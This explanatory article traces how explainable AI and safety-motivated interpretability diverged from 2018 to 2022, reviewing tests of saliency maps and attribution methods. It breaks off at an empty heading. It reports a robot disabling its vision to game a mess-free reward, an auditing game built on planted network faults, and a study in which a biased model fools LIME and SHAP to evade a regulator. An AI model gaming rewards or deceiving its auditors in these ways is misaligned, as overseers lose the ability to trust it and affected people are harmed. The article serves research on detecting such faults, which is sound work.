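# How explainable AI and safety-motivated interpretability grew apart, 2018 to 2022

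## What were the two communities in 2018?

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning systems turn inputs into outputs, and how to describe that process in terms people can follow. Between 2018 and 2022 two groups pursued it for different reasons. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) wanted to explain AI outputs to users, affected people, developers and regulators. Researchers in safety-motivated interpretability studied the insides of neural networks mainly to find or prevent dangerous behaviour in advanced AI. From 2020 many in this second group called their work mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network performs. In 2018 the two groups still shared employers, authors and much of their reading.

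### A nine-pixel classifier

Both groups studied neural networks, and a tiny network is enough to show their parts. This one has to tell whether an image contains a vertical or a horizontal bar through the middle. The image has three rows of three pixels, where a dark pixel counts as 1 and a white pixel as 0.

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The first layer here has two neurons. Neuron V has a weight of +1 for the pixels directly above and below the centre, −1 for the pixels directly left and right of it, and 0 for the other five. A vertical bar gives it an activation of 2. A horizontal bar gives a total of −2, so the activation is 0. Neuron H has the same weights with opposite signs. A second layer turns these activations into two scores, V minus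 H for "vertical" and H minus V for "horizontal", and the higher score is the network's answer. The network has 22 weights.

The gradient of a score lists, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly darker. For the image of a vertical bar, the gradient of the "vertical" score is +1 above and below the centre, −1 to the left and right, and 0 everywhere else. The centre pixel gets 0 because the vertical and horizontal bars both contain it. Drawn as a picture, the gradient is the simplest kind of saliency map, an image of which pixels mattered. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write this map as M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x, where x is the image and S_c the score for class c. The picture can show the sign of each number or only its size, which Smilkov and colleagues preferred for photographs. If it shows only the size, four pixels light up equally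 in the nine-pixel example, although two of them are blank in the original image.

Real networks get their weights from training. A program starts with random weights, measures the error on labelled examples, computes how the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly to lower the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, without anyone deciding what any particular neuron should respond to.

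GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier from 2014, has millions of weights in more than twenty layers. Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that the network's neurons detect edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. People call such a network a black box because anyone with a copy can read every weight and activation but has no explanation of what those numbers do.

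*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes a teaching tool whose networks take only two numbers as input, so a small square heatmap can show a neuron's response to every possible input. GoogLeNet takes about 150,000 numbers, so even one of its neurons cannot be pictured in full.

### Two questions

Researchers in explainable AI wanted to know why a system had made a particular decision and whether a person could rely on it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) shows why this mattered with a case from earlier medical research. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The correlation was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have given them less of the treatment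 that had helped them survive. A doctor who could see that asthma had lowered the predicted risk would have had a chance to object.

Researchers came to explainable AI (XAI) from many backgrounds. *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) analysed more than 16,000 publications and found that the vocabulary of "explainable AI" began to spread rapidly in 2016, shortly after the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme of that name. Nearly 60 percent of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field, and medicine was the field's second most productive discipline, after computer science. These counts run well past 2018, so they describe the later community better than the one that existed that year.

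Safety-motivated researchers, who had future systems in mind, instead asked what a network had learned and whether it could be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) put the worry in engineering terms. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of mess might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling its five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

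*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), a slightly later text, explains most clearly how interpretability might help with such problems. It gives Hubinger's own interpretation of what Chris Olah, by then at the AI company OpenAI, believed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In this account, researchers would look inside a system before releasing it to see what it had learned. If they found a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard the system and try again.

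Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the misclassified images. The second researcher was looking for a fault that nobody had run into yet, not explaining a single decision to a user.

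In 2018, this second question seems to have motivated a few people, whose work the wider field also read, but they could hardly be called a community. Amodei and colleagues left transparency out of their five problems and listed it among related topics, next to privacy and fairness. As late as November 2019, Hubinger remarked that Olah's thoughts on how interpretability could serve AGI safety had mostly not been recorded.

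### Common ground at Google

Olah, Dario Amodei and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, when they wrote *Concrete Problems*. Been Kim, one of the best-known researchers on explanations for people, also worked at Google, as did the visualization researchers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg helped write *SmoothGrad*, whose acknowledgements thank Olah for sharing his code.

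*SmoothGrad* deals with a nuisance in saliency maps. For a photograph, the raw gradient tends to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the photograph, compute a map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the n maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), where each ε is a new sample of Gaussian noise.

The averaged map looks cleaner, with little visible gain beyond about 50 samples. The researchers conjectured that the gradient swings sharply between images that look identical to a person, so its value at any one image means little. They also allowed that pixels scattered across the picture might really drive the network's answer, which would make the unaveraged map the accurate one. They had no ground truth to settle the matter and judged the maps by eye.

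Olah's articles from these years treat saliency maps as part of the same field as his own work. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes neural network interpretability as a young field with two threads. Attribution, which includes saliency maps, scores the parts of an input by how much they contributed to the output. Feature visualization generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network, to show what that part responds to. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), a follow-up from Google Brain, treated existing interpretability methods as components for richer user interfaces. It criticized human-computer interaction researchers for not yet engaging deeply enough with these methods, which suggests that Olah and Satyanarayan did not see them as a separate camp.

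### A word without a definition

People in both communities were also reading the same criticism of their field. Lipton argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and that researchers claimed it for their models anyway. He separated two things they were conflating: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards. A post hoc explanation, such as a saliency map, a sentence of text or a list of similar cases, can be useful without showing how the model works.

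Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as with the 22 weights above. It is decomposable if each input, weight and intermediate result has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. By these definitions, a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree, contrary to the common belief that simple model types are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton also warned that a post hoc explanation tuned to satisfy people may be plausible but misleading. In passing, he asked whether interpretability might simply mean "a low-level mechanistic understanding of our models", four years before "mechanistic interpretability" became the name of a research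 programme.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made the same complaint and tried to address it through measurement. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They argued that people need it when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A system that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanations, because its errors do little harm or long experience has shown that it works. A self-driving car does need them, because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. Safety was one of their leading reasons for wanting interpretability, and *Concrete Problems* is among the works they cite for it.

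Their proposal has three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the explanations, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
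- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formal stand-in, such as how few variables a model uses, takes the place of human judgement, and this is sound only if earlier experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

Among the human-grounded tasks, choosing the better explanation measures what people find convincing, while predicting the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, at least tests whether the explanation carries information about the model. Researchers adopted the scheme quickly, but the expensive evaluations with human subjects lagged. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* used the three levels in January 2018 and noted how few studies had involved human subjects.

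### Who belonged to what

People disagreed about what an explanation was, possibly because they wanted different things from it. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) made this argument and named four communities. Developers want to test and debug their applications. Theorists want to understand neural networks and advance the state of the art. Ethicists, who in the paper include lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, want fairness and accountability. Users, few of whom write papers in the field, have to act on the system's outputs or live with them.

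One paper proposed a single layered explanation in the hope that it could serve everybody. For a wildlife monitor that reports a gorilla, the first layer would be a saliency map, the second would label the gorilla-like features in it, and the third would show that the system does not mistake images of humans for gorillas.

In a careful 2018 account of explainable AI, Preece and colleagues divided the field into four communities. They cited Olah's feature visualization work and placed it with the theorists, so they treated Olah as part of explainable AI. None of the four communities had danger from advanced AI as its defining concern. Preece and colleagues counted themselves in more than one of the communities.

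The boundary between the two communities became sharper after 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah and to the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. They class a paper as "mechanistic" if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They do not classify papers by method, and NLP interpretability, the academic community that analyses language models, was already using many of the same methods.

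Other papers draw the boundaries differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability inside the broader XAI community. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes scattered lines of research that converged under the mechanistic label, and includes work from as early as the 1980s in that history. People therefore mostly applied the label "community" afterwards, and many researchers in 2018 fit both groups or neither.

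### Timeline, 2016 to 2022

- June 2016: Lipton presents his critique at a machine-learning conference workshop.
- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- February 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation.
- November 2017: *Feature Visualization* describes one field with two threads.
- March 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines existing methods in shared interfaces.
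- May 2018: The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation takes effect.
- October 2018: Adebayo, Kim and colleagues release randomization tests of saliency maps.
- November 2018: Computational linguists hold the first BlackboxNLP workshop.
- November 2019: Hubinger publishes his account of Olah's views on safety.
- March 2020: *Zoom In* opens the Circuits thread.
- December 2021: Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Olah among them, extend circuits work to language models.
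- March 2022: Anthropic researchers describe induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated patterns.
- September 2022: Anthropic researchers publish small models of superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons.

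## What did the tests of saliency maps find?

The SmoothGrad paper judged saliency maps by eye, because nobody knew what a correct map would look like. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups devised tests that need no correct map. They changed something that should alter a map, or something that should not, and compared the maps before and after. Several popular methods did badly. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite these papers as part of a growing scepticism about saliency methods. Olah coined a term during this period to distinguish circuit analysis from those methods.

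### The methods

Most of the methods start from the gradient of a class score S(x) and modify it. Three of them have short formulas:

- Plain gradient: ∂S/∂x
- Gradient times input: x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel
- Integrated gradients: (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, where x̄ is a baseline input that stands for the absence of a signal, often a black image

For the vertical bar in the nine-pixel classifier, the plain gradient highlighted two blank pixels as strongly as two dark ones. Gradient times input removes the blank pixels, whose input value is 0, and leaves +1 above and below the centre. These values sum to the score of 2. This is not clearly an improvement, because the formula gives every blank pixel zero. The blank pixels to the left and right are evidence for a vertical bar, since darkening them would lower the score.

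*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Suppose a score rises in step with an input until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the input raised the score. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiply by the distance between them. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the input raised the score. In general, the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

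To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the score to the pixels, layer by layer. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting maps look cleaner than maps of plain gradients.

Grad-CAM traces the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel of that layer is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels and sets negative totals to zero, which gives a blurry heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heat map by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

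### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two experiments in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They were worried because some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of edge detectors, classical image-processing tools that mark sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data.

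One experiment replaced the learned weights of the top layer, the one closest to the output, with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. It then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued to the bottom of the network. Another version randomized a single layer and left the others intact.

They used Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST). These reached 99.2 and 98.7 percent accuracy on the digits, so both had learned something that randomization could remove.

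In the other experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained the small networks until they matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorizing the examples, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argued that if a method gave the same map after diagnoses had been randomly assigned to CT scans, it could not have explained anything about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

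They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Rank correlation of the signed scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated
- Rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class
- SSIM, a structural similarity index that compares small patches of the two pictures
- Correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of local edges

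To check the measures, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. The averages were all within 0.005 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset tested, with maps that hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, which used a skeletal X-ray from a contest in estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with entirely random weights.

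Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signed rank correlation with the original maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps stayed similar by the other three measures, and a person could still make out the bird in a photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Training on shuffled labels produced much the same results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients changed in sign but still showed the outline of the digit.

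The outline survives because gradient times input gives a blank pixel zero whatever the weights are. Even a nine-pixel network with random weights therefore produces a map confined to the bar. The same happens with MNIST digits, whose background pixels are zero. Random weights also make the signs within the digit random, but a map of absolute values doesn't show this.

Edges need a different explanation, which Adebayo and colleagues worked out for a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, replaces negative results with zero and adds everything up. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring filter positions are active. In a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of activity and so the same gradient. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. They tentatively suggested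 that the same principle might hold for deep networks.

### Objections to the randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations in a short workshop version of the paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. The first reply, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), came before the longer paper was finished. It defended integrated gradients, pointing out that the method passes if one compares signed scores. In response, the longer paper reported both signed and unsigned results. The objection seems right for anyone who reads the signed scores, but many users look at a picture of absolute values.

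Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. Similar maps would then result from the task rather than from a fault in the saliency method. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained model and the image on which researchers compare the maps.

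To remove this effect, they built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99 percent accuracy. In another task, they divided the classes into two groups and put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name only the object from the first group.

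Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks and highlighted the object that determined the label. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it might be too weak a requirement to distinguish between methods at all.

Their evidence is a set of example pictures, with no similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. It is less help to somebody who has to explain an ordinary photo classifier, because in that setting the maps of trained and random networks look too similar for the user to tell apart.

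Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made a more technical criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from a conflict between the results of randomization tests and occlusion tests. In an occlusion test, researchers cover the regions that a map ranks highest and see how far the class score falls. Binder and colleagues did this for 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing up to 30 regions in each with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomization test, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the output score among the network's units, working backward from the output, also clearly beat them.

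They gave two reasons. The first is that noise does well in the randomization test. The formula for SSIM contains the factor (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned new random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score while explaining nothing. Plain gradients of deep networks are known to resemble noise, which may explain part of their good result.

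The other reason is that when a network is randomized from the top, its lower layers still respond strongly to some regions of the image and weakly to others. Strong activations usually dominate the output of the next random layer. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for a single neuron. If two equally large groups of inputs differ in strength by a factor of 10, the chance that the weak group outweighs the strong one in a positive total is at most about 3 percent.

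Some architectures, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. After one layer of ResNet-34 was randomized, its 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores. When randomization changes a network this little, an accurate saliency map should also change very little.

Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also conceded that occlusion is flawed, because it feeds the network images unlike any it was trained on. But the argument about noise is algebraic. They recommended using the randomization test only to check whether randomizing changes the map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass.

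Recent papers mostly use the test in this limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as "a complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomizes networks from the top but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation measures, lists the test under fidelity. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, also includes the test, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used it to randomize layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time.

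There is also a revised test that avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives it as

[ξ(map of random network) − ξ(map of trained network)] / ξ(map of trained network),

where ξ measures how complex a map is. A high positive value is desirable, as *REPEAT* (2024) explains, because it means that the map becomes more disorderly once the network has lost what it learned. The revised test also takes less computing time, since it needs only one fully random network.

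Newer results suggest that whether a method passes depends on the network and task. Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps changed substantially after training on shuffled labels. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomized a leaf classifier from the top layer down and measured the maps' rank correlation with the originals on 40 images. For Grad-CAM, the correlation fell to 0.39 once the top layer was random. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.75 at that point and 0.81 after the next block, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were random too. Conversely, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, which have a poor reputation on this test, do fairly well in a weather model.

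### Shifting the input

Networks receive images as numbers on an arbitrary scale. The darkest pixel can be 0 or −1, as long as the network is adjusted to match. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues argued in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) that if a change of scale doesn't affect the network's output, it shouldn't affect the saliency map either. They called this requirement input invariance.

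A single neuron with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0 is enough to show the problem. The bias is a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. For the input (3, 1), the output is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, and gradient times input gives (6, −1). Adding 1 to each input value makes the input (4, 2) and raises the weighted sum by 2 − 1 = 1, so lowering the bias by 1 restores the output to 2·4 − 1·2 − 1 = 5. The gradient is still (2, −1), but gradient times input is now (8, −2), even though the adjusted neuron gives the same output as before for every corresponding input.

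Integrated gradients can fix this if the baseline shifts too. With the baseline left at (0, 0), the result is again (8, −2), which adds up to 6 instead of 5 because the output at (0, 0) is now −1. With the baseline at (1, 1), the shifted position of (0, 0), the result is (4 − 1, 2 − 1) ⊙ (2, −1) = (6, −1), as in the original. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls the general rule affine scale invariance. Shifting or stretching the input and the baseline together, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the attributions unchanged.

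Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on two versions of a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both had the same weights and 98.3 percent accuracy, with biases adjusted for the shift. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros, but identical maps with a black image as the baseline, because black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the data and so moved with the shift. SmoothGrad's maps matched only when those of the method it averaged did.

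They then added a different amount to each pixel, in the pattern of a checkered box, and adjusted the biases again. The network's answers stayed the same, but the checkered box appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. In another demonstration, they built the shift from a hand-drawn cat. Someone who controls how the data are prepared could plant a picture in the explanation this way.

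A baseline shifted by the same checkered box would have cancelled it, by the same arithmetic as above. The weakness is therefore in fixed rules for choosing a baseline, such as "all pixels at the lowest value", which cannot match a shift that varies across the image. This matters in practice because the method does not determine the baseline, so the user has to pick one. A black image seems natural for photographs, but for sound or text it is harder to know what would count as the absence of a signal, and harder to notice from the result that the choice was bad.

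### Changing the map but not the prediction

Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes that leave the classification alone and alter the explanation. For an image x, a network N and a map I(x; N), they searched for the perturbation δ that solves

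maximize D( I(x; N), I(x + δ; N) )
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and Prediction(x + δ; N) = Prediction(x; N).

D measures how different the two maps are. The first constraint keeps the change to each pixel value within ε, so that a person cannot see it, and the second keeps the predicted label the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. One lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrated importance in a region chosen in advance. Each attack took up to 300 small steps in the direction that increased D. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within small regions and gives no direction to follow, so they computed the steps on a smoothed copy of the network. The resulting images also worked against the original.

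The attacks succeeded against plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack. In one photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

Random changes to the pixels also disturbed the rankings, which is perhaps more worrying for ordinary users than a deliberate attack. The researchers took 512 ImageNet photographs and moved every pixel value up or down at random by ε = 8. For all three methods, on average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps remained more or less intact, so a user who looks only at the rough location of the bright area is safer than one who relies on individual pixels.

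A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere and an attack can't change it. A deep network's score surface bends in many places, and tiny changes to many thousands of pixels can together move an image across one of these bends. This fits the conjecture behind SmoothGrad that gradients differ sharply between images that look the same to a person.

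Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that a plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input, both before and after the perturbation, but that this sensitivity varies greatly between neighbouring inputs. This is a sound defence of the gradient, but it will not satisfy a doctor who wants to know where to take a biopsy and gets a different answer from a scan that looks the same.

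The methods that do well differ across the three tests. Ideally, a map would change in the test in the first column and stay the same in the other two.

| Method | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Input shift (Kindermans and colleagues) | Small perturbation (Ghorbani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Changes | Not tested |
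| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the baseline | Changes, but hardest to attack |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Stays the same | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Not tested | Not tested |

### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Many XAI researchers worked with tables of data about people instead of images, and there the usual tools were LIME and SHAP. Both work without access to the inside of a model. Given an input x, they create altered copies x′, record the model's answers f(x′) and fit a simple linear model g by minimizing

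Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π_x(x′) + Ω(g).

The weight π_x(x′) makes copies close to x count for more, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a racist model and has to let a regulator examine it with these tools. The altered copies are the weak point. LIME makes them by adding random noise to every value in a table, and the results look so unlike real people's records that a program can learn to recognize them. The company can therefore wrap its model in a switch:

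e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the biased model and ψ a harmless one. Real applicants get the biased decisions. The explanation tool sends mostly artificial records, so it ends up describing ψ.

They built this for three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities), and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The biased models used only race, or only gender for German Credit. The harmless model used an irrelevant feature, and a random forest distinguished real records from artificial ones.

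LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every test case in COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and for 91 percent in German Credit. For one defendant, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the irrelevant feature received 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack still moved the sensitive feature out of first place in 100 percent of cases for Communities and Crime, 85 percent for German Credit and 84 percent for COMPAS. When the harmless model used two irrelevant features, the success rate fell to 71 percent for Communities and Crime and 67 percent for COMPAS.

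The version that fooled LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the biased model, but the version that fooled SHAP agreed with the biased model on only 75 to 91 percent of them. With that version, the company would have given up some of the discrimination it was trying to hide.

The attacker also needs to know which tool the regulator will use, since a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The result concerns deliberate fraud, which is the case that matters for an audit, and does not show that LIME is wrong about a model whose makers are honest. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* set out to foil this attack.

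### What no complete method can guarantee

These results left open the possibility that a better attribution method would pass every test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ruled that out for a large class of methods. Their theorem covers any method that is complete, in the sense above, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Supporters of these methods had counted the properties in their favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that several sets of axioms that include completeness single out integrated gradients as the only suitable method, although each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

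The problem is easy to see with one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another's rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both, but increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. If the input is a loan applicant's income and the output a credit score, the applicant can't tell from an attribution of +1 whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the score.

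Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for every pair of local behaviours one might want to tell apart, provided the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks are. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. They express the consequence in the terms of statistical testing. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of being right when the first is true and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each taken for the worst model. The theorem is

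specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete, and for small enough changes it does show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images, where the researchers treated each pixel as a feature.

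People use attributions for such questions. In one study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took SHAP-style values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the values cannot support this conclusion without further assumptions, though the conclusion may still be true. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with different values of the feature and recording the output.

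*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features, and proves that this can succeed where scoring single features cannot.

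## What did each community conclude from those tests?

Explainable AI researchers disagreed about what to do next. Some kept post hoc explanations and tested them on practical jobs, such as finding faults in a model, while others measured how often different methods gave conflicting explanations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted people to use simpler models instead of explaining black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Safety-motivated researchers concentrated on features and weights, a direction Chris Olah had taken before the best-known tests came out.

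### Finding bugs with explanations

Few people need to explain a network with random weights, so in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted more realistic faults and checked whether attribution maps revealed them. Been Kim co-authored both this paper and the 2018 randomization tests.

In one case the researchers gave all birds one kind of background and all dogs another, so that a classifier could learn the background instead of the animal. The maps exposed this, but they did not reliably reveal mislabelled training examples. Guided backpropagation and related methods again failed to detect when upper layers had been randomized. People given the maps to help them spot defective models relied mostly on the models' predictions.

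The background test was generous, because the researchers knew what to look for. A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, dropped this assumption. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a text tag, a stripe or a slight blur gave away the label, and made three comparisons:

- **Known artefact:** They explained the faulty model's answer for an image with the artefact and checked whether the explanation pointed to it.
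- **Unknown artefact:** They explained the faulty model's answer for a clean image and checked whether the result differed from a sound model's explanation. A user who has never heard of the artefact may see only clean images.
- **False alarm:** They explained a sound model's answer for an image with the artefact and checked whether the model wrongly appeared to rely on it.

They tested feature attributions, rankings of the most influential training images, and concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space that separate examples of a human concept from other examples. None of the three methods was effective when the user did not know about the artefact, and the blur was especially hard to find. Feature attributions also raised false alarms.

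This resembles the problem in Olah's auditing game, where a researcher has to find a fault that nobody has described. Concept activation vectors are limited here because the user must supply examples of the concept, and so must already suspect it.

### When methods disagree

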